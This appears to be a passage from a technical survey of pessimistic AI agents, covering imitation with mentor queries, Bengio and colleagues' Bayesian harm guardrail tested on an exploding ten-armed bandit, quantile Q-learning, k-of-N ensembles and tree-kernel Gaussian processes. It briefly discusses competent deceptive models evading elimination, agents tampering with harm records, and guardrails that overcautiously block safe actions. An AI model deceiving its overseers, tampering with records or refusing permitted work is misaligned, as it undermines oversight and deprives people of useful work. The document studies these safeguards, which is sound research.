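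Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, and that the bound in the paper is worse still. α must be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. But he thought the case unrealistic, because early on a typical answer would contradict a large share of the models at once. If each answer eliminates half of them, 20 answers are enough for a million models. The paper therefore suggests an initial period in which the demonstrator acts alone, as for the pessimistic agent. Christiano replied that this helps only until the remaining models are all competent, and that competent, deceptive ones would avoid being eliminated together.

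Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a different query rule in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It requires setting in advance an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of harmful models and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true model. For deterministic demonstrators with two actions, the number of queries is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is on the order of a hundred, whereas Christiano's case could require a million. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic demonstrators but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

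Setting α too high is dangerous in the same kind of model class. Koen Holtman, commenting on the same post, imagined ten billion models that had all predicted equally well so far. With α = 10⁻⁴, the plausible set holds only 10,000 of them and will almost certainly leave out the true one. If those 10,000 all predict the same harmful action, the imitator takes it without asking the demonstrator. Avoiding this requires α below 10⁻¹⁰.

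Vlad Mikulik added that if a program only approximates the posterior, its top models may all make the same mistake, in which case no disagreement would trigger a query. Cohen agreed and claimed the result only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. Three years later, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proposed the imitator as a base policy for reinforcement-trained language models. They described it as intractable and said they still lacked the tools to evaluate the proposal empirically.

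## A ten-armed bandit that can explode

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest probability of *harm* that any plausible theory assigns to an action, and block the action if that probability is too high. This filter, which they call a *guardrail*, can be applied to an ordinary reward maximiser. Their experiment uses a slot machine that explodes when its payout is too high, and measures how much the guardrail reduces the agent's reward.

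### Two bounds on the probability of harm

A theory here is a world-model that also gives each action a probability of harm. Only the true theory's probability matters, but nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on that probability that it can compute from the posterior.

The first bound is for independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. To compute it, we multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it gives to the action, then take the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this is at least the true harm probability, because the true theory eventually has the largest weight and another theory can only match its product by predicting at least as much harm. The result doesn't include an estimate of how many observations are enough.

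An agent's data are not independent, because what it has seen affects what it does next. The second bound allows for this by using the α plausible set. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability in the plausible set is at least the true harm probability for every action at every step. As with the imitator, the proof shows that the true theory probably never leaves the set.

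Bengio and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that doesn't need the set. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm probability, divided by δ × w. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, the division multiplies that product by 10,240, so the bound is usually far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

The requirement on α comes from a limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall, and no better limit holds in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives the first observation a 10% chance of being a 1, while its only rival gives it a 100% chance. Suppose also that the two theories make identical predictions after that. If the first observation is a 1, which happens 10% of the time, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.001 and stays there.

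The second bound is also relevant to faulty records of harm. In one theory, "harm" might mean that harm occurred, and in another, that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two theories, and both are likely to stay in the plausible set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. The experiment didn't test this, because its explosions depend only on the reward the agent observes.

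### The set-up

In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, like the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms here has a random subset of ten features, drawn at the start of an episode. The agent is given each arm's features but not the reward vector, a random list of ten bits that marks which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are marked, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 1.

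Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible reward vectors corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts with equal weight on all of them. A reward from one arm is also evidence about every other arm that shares its features. The agent picks arms with a *Boltzmann policy* at temperature 2, meaning that an arm's probability is proportional to e^(expected reward / 2). An arm whose expected reward is two points higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

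If a single reward exceeds a threshold, E, the bandit explodes and the episode is over. Otherwise it lasts up to 25 steps. Bengio and colleagues set E to an estimate of the average reward of the best arm, averaged over random draws of the problem. That works out at about 4.1, which gives these risks:

| Features of the arm that pay | Chance of an explosion per pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.09% |
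| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |

So the arms with the highest expected reward are also the most dangerous, which is meant to mimic a conflict between profit and safety. Mentee's gridworld was easier in this respect, because its traps reduced reward, so an agent seeking only reward still had a reason to avoid them. The bandit agent considers only expected reward and ignores what it would lose if the episode ended, so its safety depends entirely on the guardrail. But the danger is easy to learn about in the bandit, because the agent can infer from ordinary rewards how likely an arm is to explode, without ever setting off an explosion.

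### Four guardrails

At every step, the guardrail estimates each arm's probability of harm and removes any arm whose estimate exceeds a limit, C. The agent then chooses from the remaining arms. If none remain, the episode ends, because there is no mentor to ask.

Bengio and colleagues compared four ways of making the estimate:

- The *independent-data rule* uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability.
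- The *plausible-set rule* uses the highest harm probability in the α set.
- The *posterior average* weights every theory's harm probability by its posterior weight.
- The *cheating guardrail* uses the harm probability under the true reward vector, which a real guardrail wouldn't know.

The independent-data rule has no guarantee here, for two reasons. The agent's policy changes as it learns, so its data aren't independent. Two reward vectors can also be indistinguishable, for example if they differ only in a feature that no arm has.

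An example with three theories shows how the estimates differ. The theories have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Under them, the probability that a given action causes harm is 0.01, 0.15 and 0.90, respectively.

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-data rule | 0.90 | reject |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.90 | reject |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.15 | reject |
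| Plausible set, α = 0.5 | 0.01 | allow |
| Posterior average | 0.09 | allow |

With α = 0.5, only the first theory is left in the set, and the worst case is nine times lower than the plain average. Taking the worst case over a small enough set can therefore be less cautious than taking the average.

### Caution against reward

Over 10,000 episodes, the plausible-set rule rejected few arms when α was near 1, and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but this trend began to reverse at C = 0.1 because agents that exploded early had no time left to earn anything. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. This happened even at larger values of C, because the worst-case risk in a large plausible set tends to be well above the true risk.

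In between, the plausible-set rule performed much like the posterior average. At some settings it had lower reward and more deaths, and at others the opposite. The posterior average had no deaths at small C and frequent deaths at larger C, and its reward was generally lower than the cheating guardrail's. The independent-data rule was about as conservative as the plausible-set rule with a low α.

Much of this pattern is already present at the first step, before the agent has any data. With C = 0.1 and E at 4.1, the probabilities are easy to work out:

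| Guardrail | Arms it allows at the first step | Share of arms | Chance that it rejects all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | At most two features that pay | 53% | 3% |
| Posterior average | At most four features | 38% | 1% |
| Plausible set with α below 1/1,024 | At most two features | 5% | 57% |
| Independent-data rule | At most two features | 5% | 57% |

When all the weights are equal, an α below 1/1,024 keeps every reward vector, including the one in which every feature yields reward, so the worst case for an arm is that all of its features yield reward. The independent-data rule selects the same vector, because with equal weights the theory that predicts the most harm has the largest product. Both guardrails therefore stop the agent before its first pull in more than half of all episodes.

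At the other extreme, with α near 1, the agent keeps only one of 1,024 equally likely reward vectors. The program's tie-breaking order determines which one, and the definition allows any fixed order. If the order began with the vector in which no feature gives a reward, every arm would look harmless at the first step.

An agent under the strict version of the guardrail can sometimes gain access to more arms. Suppose α is 0.00009 and the only arm the agent may pull has two features, neither of which yields reward. After about eight pulls, the guardrail can rule out the theories in which one or both features yield reward. In the worst case, an arm with those two features and two others then has only two that yield reward, so the guardrail allows it. But if both of the first arm's features do yield reward, pulling it doesn't make any other arms available.

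### Why C = 0.1 is not a safe limit

Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at C = 0.1. It evaluates each action separately, and an episode can have up to 25 actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a 10% risk, the chance of dying during a 25-action episode would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, about 93%.

That is the most that C = 0.1 could permit, and the cheating guardrail should do better. If E is 4.1, no arm has a risk between 1.7% and 13%, so the riskiest arm it can allow has a risk of 1.7%. Pulling such an arm 25 times leads to an explosion about 35% of the time. Any C between 1.7% and 13% therefore has the same effect on the cheating guardrail. The other guardrails can still let a dangerous arm through, because they can underestimate its risk.

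Designers can fix this by dividing an acceptable total risk among the steps. If they want at most a 10% chance of an explosion per 25-step episode, C can be no higher than about 0.004. An agent that acts indefinitely would need a limit that shrinks over time, or a limit on the total risk rather than on the risk of each action.

### What the guarantee is worth here

The guarantee requires α to be below δ/1,024. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1, so α has to be below about 0.0001, which is in the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything.

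Suppose the designers want the theorem to limit the chance of an explosion to 10% per episode. They could allow 5% for the chance that the true theory leaves the plausible set and 5% for the 25 actions, so that α is below 0.00005 and C is 0.002. At the first step the guardrail then allows only arms with at most one feature. About 90% of episodes have no such arm among the ten, so the agent is safe mainly because it almost never acts. No other division of the 10% would allow arms with two features, because their worst-case risk is 1.7% per pull.

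A larger α lets the agent act, but the theorem then guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the probability, 1 − 1,024α, is zero or less for any α above 0.001.

To see how loose the bound is, Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or explosions. They recorded how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees.

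The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an overestimate does little for safety. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates at large α were usually too low. The agent's uniform prior probably explains these low estimates. An arm with four features that give reward has six features on average, and before seeing any data the agent expects half of those six to give reward. Its initial best guess is therefore three, which implies a 13% risk instead of 45%. A small plausible set contains mostly theories close to the best guess, so its worst-case risk is also too low early in an episode.

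These estimates also benefited from data that a guarded agent wouldn't have. An agent choosing uniformly pulls dangerous arms and learns from them, but a guardrail is meant to prevent those pulls.

### A prior that is exactly right

The experiment gives the posterior average an advantage it would rarely have in practice. The program draws the true reward vector uniformly at random, and the agent's prior is uniform over the same 1,024 vectors. This makes the posterior average perfectly calibrated, so when it gives a 5% risk, the arm explodes 5% of the time. No rule based on the same information can estimate the average risk better, so using a worst-case estimate instead can only shift the balance between deaths and reward.

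Pessimism should matter more when the prior is wrong. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million, it may barely affect the posterior average for a long time, while a plausible set with a small enough α includes it. The exploding bandit does not include this case. A useful variant would keep the 1,024 vectors but draw the true one from a distribution that favors vectors with low prior weight.

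*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. The paper's agent, built for simple problems such as bandits, can average over some hypotheses with ordinary weights and take the worst case over others, which it leaves unweighted. In an environment with no good basis for a prior, it had lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent. That supports planning for the worst when no prior can be trusted, but it doesn't test the guardrail, because the designer chooses which hypotheses to leave unweighted and the guardrail selects its plausible set by posterior weight.

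### Adding a mentor

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution. A simple theory might fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a safe action is harmful, and they have no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but their experiment doesn't include one.

The bandit shows why a mentor could help a great deal. An arm with five features, only one of which adds to its reward, has a true risk of 0.09% per pull, but at the first step a strict guardrail estimates the risk at 81%. Because the guardrail forbids the pull, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. A mentor who knew the arm was safe could pull it instead. With α = 0.00009 and C = 0.1, two rewards close to 1 would be enough for the guardrail to drop every theory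 in which three or more of the five features add to the reward, and to allow the arm from then on.

Letting the agent do nothing would be a poor substitute for querying a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a bandit agent that has no mentor and can either follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. The rewards from acting can be arbitrarily negative, so the agent should abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining makes sense when new situations keep arriving and some of them are familiar. In the exploding bandit, the arms stay the same for the whole episode. If the agent abstained because the guardrail had rejected every arm, it would learn nothing, and the guardrail would reject all ten arms again at the next step.

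*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that gives control to a mentor when the best value it expects to achieve falls to −1 or below. Ordinary rewards can't bring its value above 1, but its prior includes worlds in which the value drops to −L. The paper proves that the mentor rarely takes over. For the ideal agent, the trigger for handing over control is undecidable, so a program would have to approximate it.

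### From 1,024 theories to a usable guardrail

The bandit is small enough for a program to update every theory exactly and find the most cautious one by checking them all. With 40 features instead of ten, there would be about a trillion reward vectors. Bengio and colleagues announced the paper in a forum post, where one of them called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments". He expected readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and he agreed.

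Besides estimating the posterior, a practical guardrail would have to search for a cautious theory each time the agent wants to act. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose candidates and adjusting the sampling to favour the most relevant ones. They also doubt that complete theories of the world would be small enough to work with, and would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Someone also has to translate an ordinary-language description of harm into an event that can be assigned a probability, whereas the bandit defines harm with a single number.

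Another problem is that the agent proposing the actions might find and exploit errors in the learned estimates. The bandit has no such errors because its posterior is exact.

Later proposals have developed the guardrail mostly in theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic predictor, Scientist AI, that would estimate the probability of harm from another system's actions and block any action for which that probability exceeds a threshold. It would also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, since a probability conditional on such a premise is unreliable.

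*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted harm from giving an answer with that from withholding it. The system withholds the answer if giving it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The exploding bandit doesn't need this comparison, because doing nothing there is perfectly safe. The paper also recommends a safety margin for errors in the estimates. With a limit of 0.1 and errors of up to 0.02, the guardrail would allow only answers with estimates below 0.08.

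But this newer guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true theory. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, the posterior and the guardrail may both miss it. The guarantee is therefore closer to the bandit experiment's posterior average than to its plausible-set rule, which was meant to bound the probability of harm under the true theory. No one seems to have rerun the exploding bandit with a mentor, a wrong prior or a learned posterior.

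## Pessimistic value estimates from quantiles, ensembles and Gaussian processes

In problems larger than the exploding bandit, a designer can avoid listing theories by having the agent track its uncertainty about each action's value and act on the low end of each estimate. Researchers have tried this with a table of quantiles and, for uncertain rewards, with an ensemble of neural networks. A fast kind of Gaussian process that Cohen helped develop could also work.

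### Ignorance and randomness

An agent can be uncertain about an action's outcome because the outcome is random or because the agent has too little data. Pessimism should apply to the second case. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses expected reward within each world-model, so it does not penalize randomness when it knows the odds.

Suppose an agent has tried three slot machines. Machines A and B each pay either 1 or 0. A has paid 500 times in 1,000 tries, and B has paid once in two tries. Machine C has paid exactly 0.3 in each of 1,000 tries. The table uses the 5% quantile, the number that the true figure has only a 5% chance of falling below. For A and B, the agent starts with a uniform prior over the machine's chance of paying.

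| Machine | Estimated average payout | 5% quantile of the next payout | 5% quantile of the average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that is pessimistic about the next payout picks C. It gives up 0.2 per pull to avoid randomness that it understands well, and it can't tell A from B. An agent that is pessimistic about the average payout picks A and avoids B, the machine it knows little about.

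*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the full distribution of an agent's future reward. This method doesn't separate ignorance from randomness, so an agent that used it to avoid risk would avoid every random outcome, familiar or not.

### A table of quantiles

Q-learning is a standard method that needs no world-model. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the program moves the entry a small step η towards a new estimate:

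Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built a pessimistic agent at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme for new collaborators, with Michael Cohen as their research mentor. The agent keeps a distribution over each Q-value and acts on its i-quantile, where i is below 0.5. A smaller i makes the agent more pessimistic, as a β closer to 1 does for the Bayesian agent. The team named the method Distributional Q-Learning, but according to the front page of their code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, the distribution represents the agent's ignorance about Q-values, not the randomness of outcomes.

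Choosing an action only requires comparing a few numbers in a table, with no posterior over worlds to update and no search through futures.

The team's summary and the repository's front page describe the method but don't give the exact update or query rule. A natural query rule would copy Cohen and Hutter's, using the agent's highest low quantile as Y and an estimate of the mentor's value as X.

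If the program updates each estimate using a low quantile of the next state's value, it applies pessimism again at every future step. This would make the agent overly pessimistic, as the stepwise minimum does in Cohen and Hutter's Algorithm 2.

The team tested their agent in a small gridworld with random rewards and transitions. Cliffs surround the grid, and an agent that steps over one gets zero reward forever. The mentor was safe but otherwise acted at random. The agent eventually earned more than its mentor and stopped asking for help, and it never fell off a cliff. The summary gives no figures for these results.

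The test was probably not very demanding, because an agent that refused every move its mentor had never made should also have stayed on the grid. The mentor never steps over a cliff, so the agent has no data on that move. With a uniform prior on values between 0 and 1, an untried action has a 5% quantile of 0.05, while an action that has returned 1 in seven of ten tries, and 0 otherwise, has a 5% quantile of 0.44. Almost any action that the mentor has shown to work therefore ranks above an untried one.

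The table also relies on states recurring, which Cohen and Hutter wanted to avoid. If each entry is separate, an agent that learns about one edge of the grid learns nothing about the others.

The repository's front page lists how far each part of the project got:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Quantile agent with a finite table | done |
| Quantile agent with deep learning, for continuous states | in progress |
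| Cliff gridworld for a faithful Bayesian agent | done |
| The faithful Bayesian agent | on hold |
| Pessimism added to a standard deep Q-learning agent | on hold |

For the continuous version, some of the team planned to estimate quantiles with gated linear networks, a type of neural network, and to test the agent on balancing a pole on a moving cart without ever dropping it. Because the faithful agent was on hold, they had no baseline for checking whether the quantile agent queries the mentor, acts and avoids danger in the same way as the agent it approximates.

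### The k worst of N networks

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, the agent trains with rewards in a familiar world, then has to act without them in an unfamiliar one. It can't learn anything new there, so its caution has to come from what it already knows.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, each starting from different random weights and training on the familiar examples in a different order. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, where many different predictions fit the training data equally well. The team treats each network as a rough sample from a posterior over reward functions.

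The agent then computes a cautious policy using *k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization*. Counterfactual regret minimization comes from game theory, and Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling developed the k-of-N version in 2012. For a single decision, the program starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Find the k networks under which the current policy earns the least, and average their predictions.
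3. For each action, calculate the *regret*: how much more reward it would earn than the current policy, according to that average.
4. Add any positive regret to the action's running total. The next policy picks each action with a probability proportional to its total.

Suppose the agent sees a strange image and can answer "1", answer "7" or ask for help. At first, it chooses each action a third of the time.

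| | Reward for "1" | Reward for "7" | Reward for help | Policy's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With k = 1 and N = 3, the program uses only network 2. The regrets are −0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, so the next policy answers "7" a third of the time and asks for help otherwise. With k = N = 3, the program averages all three networks. The next policy then answers "1" 69% of the time and "7" 31% of the time, and never asks for help.

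The ratio k/N sets the level of pessimism. As N grows with this ratio fixed, the program optimises the average result over the worst k/N of the posterior, a standard risk measure called *conditional value at risk*. This is less pessimistic than optimising the worst case over a set of plausible hypotheses. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis, while a risky one is worth 0.9 under hypotheses with 99% of the posterior weight and 0 under the rest.

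| Rule | Score of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.89 | risky |
| 5% quantile | 0.90 | risky |
| 1-of-20 | 0.74 | risky |
| Worst case over the plausible set, β = 0.995 | 0 | safe |

The quantile is unaffected by any disaster with a probability below 5%, so here it is slightly less cautious than the plain average. The disaster can affect the 1-of-20 rule's estimate, but 82% of the rule's batches contain no network that predicts it. N would have to be at least 59 for the 1-of-N rule to choose the safe action. An ensemble can also contain no network that predicts the disaster, and then no choice of k and N would help.

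### Asking for help with strange images

In the first task, the agent learns from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten of its actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh action always earns 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call it "ask for help", but no mentor answers, and the agent learns nothing from asking.

The agent was then shown pictures of clothing and letters. An ordinary agent, which picks the action that a single network rates highest, asked for help on about 2% of the clothing and 1% of the letters. The 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The letters it didn't ask about tended to resemble digits, like "o" and "s".

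Those figures come from optimising a separate policy for each image. When the program optimised one policy for all the images, the 1-of-20 policy asked on only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. This is because the program then picks the network with the worst average over thousands of images, which may not be especially pessimistic on any one image. The stronger caution therefore requires rerunning the optimisation for every new input.

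A policy can also hedge by guessing at random. Suppose each network assigns all its probability to one digit, but the networks split evenly over m digits. Choosing randomly among those digits then has an expected reward of 1/m under every network, so asking for help, with a reward of 0.25, is better only when m is more than four. This may explain why the reward for help had a large effect. When it was 0.1, the same as the expected reward from guessing randomly among all ten digits, the cautious policies asked less often. When it was 0.5, they asked about almost every unfamiliar image.

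Caution only slightly reduced the share of familiar digits named correctly. With a separate optimisation for each image, the 1-of-20 policy named 96.9% of the digits correctly and asked for help on 2.8%, while the average-case policy (10-of-10) named 99.4% correctly.

The ensemble also has to learn that asking for help is reliable. The reward for asking never varies, so training tends to make every network predict the same constant for it, whatever the image. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k/N no longer made the agent more cautious with unfamiliar images. With 10% of the digits, lowering k/N made the agent more cautious again, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset.

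But this is still a guess about unfamiliar situations. The networks all predict that help will be worth 0.25 on a picture of a boot only because it was worth 0.25 on every digit. If asking for help were harmful in the new environment, all their predictions would be too high.

### Less obvious caution

The first task has an obvious safe action, so a program that detected unfamiliar images could respond to them with that action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues didn't include such a detector among their baselines, but it would be less useful in their other tasks.

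The second task has no help action. Naming digit a correctly earns a + 1, and naming it wrongly loses (a + 2)/9. A random guess of any digit has an expected reward of −0.1, but a wrong "0" loses only 0.22 and a wrong "9" loses 1.22. The cautious response to a strange image is therefore a low digit. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose systematically lower digits than the others. On letters, the differences were smaller when the program optimised for all images together.

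The third task adds a help action, which gives a reward of 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and a penalty of 1.22 otherwise. On strange images, the cautious policies chose this action much more often than the average-case policy when help was available. When help was unavailable, they never chose it and picked lower digits instead.

Caution reduced accuracy more here. With a separate optimisation for each familiar digit and help available, the 1-of-20 policy named 84% correctly and asked for help on 10%. Without help, it named 89% correctly. The average-case policy named 99% correctly with or without help.

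### Driving past unfamiliar obstacles

The last task requires planning. The agent drives a car up a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, at 0 to 3 squares per step. It can change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or keep going, but it can't ask for help. It earns 1 for each square it moves forward, and loses 2 for each ditch square it crosses and twice its speed for driving over an obstacle. It can see only two squares ahead, so at full speed it can't see everything it might hit.

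During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the test they also appear on the road, and the networks have no data on the penalty for hitting one there. Some networks predict the same penalty as in the ditch, so the reward for driving over an obstacle would be −3 at full speed and −1 at a speed of 1. A network that predicted no penalty would predict a reward of 3 at full speed.

With N = 20 and k ranging from 1 to 20, the more pessimistic policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The average-case policy almost always drove at full speed. The paper shows these results only in a graph. According to the 2021 version by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, training the 2,000 networks for this task took about 833 hours of processor time, but computing each policy from them took three minutes.

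The theory behind k-of-N previously covered only tasks with a set number of steps, so the team extended it for the driving task, which has no fixed end. They prove that, with high probability and enough iterations, the best policy the program has produced comes arbitrarily close to the best possible k-of-N score. The bound is too loose to be informative about the experiment, because with five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 iterations, it allows an error of more than 44 times the largest possible reward. Reducing that to a tenth of the largest reward would take at least 20 million iterations. In the image tasks, the policies' scores levelled off quickly within the 100 iterations, and the team reports similar progress in the driving task.

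The agent is also uncertain only about rewards. It knows exactly how the car moves and how obstacles appear, so it can't be cautious about a road that might be icy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that if the agent were unsure about such things, a sound algorithm would apparently have to search through policies that depend on the whole history. Cohen and Hutter's agent does this, which makes its search exponential. The program also stores its policy as a table and evaluates it exactly in every iteration, which would have to change before it could handle larger worlds.

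### A fast Gaussian process

Training 2,000 networks to find out where predictions are uncertain takes a lot of computation. A *Gaussian process* gives this information directly. It is a probability distribution over functions and, given some data, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the function's value at any other input. The 5% quantile of that value is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, so a pessimistic estimate requires almost no extra work.

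A function called the *kernel* determines how closely the values at two inputs are related. With most kernels, fitting n data points exactly takes time proportional to n³, because the program has to invert an n × n matrix. With 1.3 million points, the matrix has 1.7 trillion entries.

Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, present a kernel that reduces the time for fitting and prediction to roughly n log n. It first rescales every coordinate of an input to lie between 0 and 1. It then writes each coordinate in binary and arranges all the bits in a fixed order that it learns from the data. These bits describe a path down a binary tree, and the kernel depends only on how far two paths run together:

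k(x, x′) = sum of wᵢ over every i for which the first i bits of x and x′ match

For a tree of depth three with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, two inputs have a kernel value of 0.3 if they share only their first bit and 0.8 if they share only their first two. Suppose the prior mean is zero everywhere and a noiseless measurement of the function at one input gives 1.

| Leading bits shared with the measured input | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile |
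|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | −1.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.64 |

The pessimistic estimate falls quickly as inputs become less familiar. For completely unfamiliar inputs it depends only on the prior, so if a designer set the prior mean too high, the agent would act boldly on those inputs.

The tree makes the computation fast. Each node contributes the same weight to every pair of points below it, so the large matrix is a sum of simple blocks, one for each node. The program adds these blocks in order from the bottom of the tree to the top, using a standard formula to update the inverse after each one, without ever writing out the full matrix. The work for each level of the tree is proportional to n, and the log n comes from sorting the points to find which ones share a node.

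The tree also makes the predictions discontinuous. In one dimension, 0.499 and 0.501 differ in their first bit, so the kernel treats them as unrelated. A pessimistic agent with good data at 0.499 could treat 0.501 as completely unknown. An ensemble of trees with different bit orders helps in several dimensions, because the bits of other coordinates can come first.

### Regression results and use in agents

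Cohen and colleagues tested the kernel on 12 standard regression datasets, using a single tree and an ensemble of 20. They compared it with the widely used Matérn kernel and with two faster methods that summarise the data with a limited number of points. The tree ensemble gave the held-out data the highest likelihood on six datasets and had the lowest error on five, counting ties. The tree kernel was the fastest on three of the four largest datasets.

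The results varied a lot between datasets. Each cell in this selection gives the tree ensemble's result first and the Matérn kernel's second, and lower is always better. Negative log likelihood measures how well the whole predicted distribution fits, not just its mean.

| Dataset | Data points | Error | Negative log likelihood | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin40k | 25,600 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.87 / −0.26 | 1.4 / 0.7 |
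| 3DRoad | 278,319 | 0.19 / 0.10 | −0.25 / 0.91 | 1.9 / 126 |
| Buzz | 373,280 | 0.80 / 0.29 | 1.20 / 0.27 | 20 / 571 |
| HouseElectric | 1,311,539 | 0.03 / 0.06 | −2.57 / −0.15 | 118 / 576 |

The Matérn results come from an earlier paper, which used eight processors for the three larger datasets. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimated how long a single processor would have taken.

For a pessimistic agent, the likelihood matters more than the error, because the agent's caution depends on the predicted spread. On 3DRoad, the tree ensemble had nearly twice the error of the Matérn kernel but a much better likelihood. On Kin40k and Buzz, the ensemble was clearly worse on both measures. The held-out data came from the same datasets as the training data, so these scores don't show how well the kernel recognises the unfamiliar situations where an agent would need it.

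The kernel is also part of Cohen's 2023 Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, which develops the theory of the pessimistic agent. But Cohen and colleagues report only regression experiments for the kernel, and no one seems to have published a pessimistic agent that uses it.

One could replace the quantile agent's table with this kernel, so that the agent uses what it learns about one state to estimate values in similar states. The kernel's predictions have jumps, which rule out methods that follow a gradient to the best action, but an agent with a few discrete actions could compare their quantiles directly. A harder problem is that regression assumes exact or noisy measurements of the function, and a Q-learning agent never observes the long-run value of an action. It calculates a target from its own estimate for the next state, so any error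 in that estimate would enter the Gaussian process as data, and the predicted spread could be too narrow.

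## Agents that ask for help with finite-time bounds

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and Mentee catch up with their mentors in the limit, but the theorems don't bound how long that takes. Both agents have to allow for almost any computable world. Designers who assume more about the world or the mentor can bound how much reward the agent loses, and how often it asks for help, over a fixed number of steps. These bounds hold even when some mistakes are permanent.

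### A finite list of worlds with traps

The basic example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) amounts to a machine with two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 1 at every step, but pulling lever B even once breaks the machine, which then gives no reward ever again. In a second world, the levers' roles are swapped. An agent that can learn only by pulling levers can't do well in both worlds. Most earlier bounds avoided this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the world restarts. Kosoy instead gives the agent an advisor, to whom it can delegate any single action.

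The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each pairs a world with a policy for the advisor, and one of them is true. The worlds are Markov decision processes that share a finite set of states, each with a known reward. In every pair, the advisor must be *ε-sane*, meaning that she never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state she takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. An advisor who avoids traps but otherwise acts at random can qualify.

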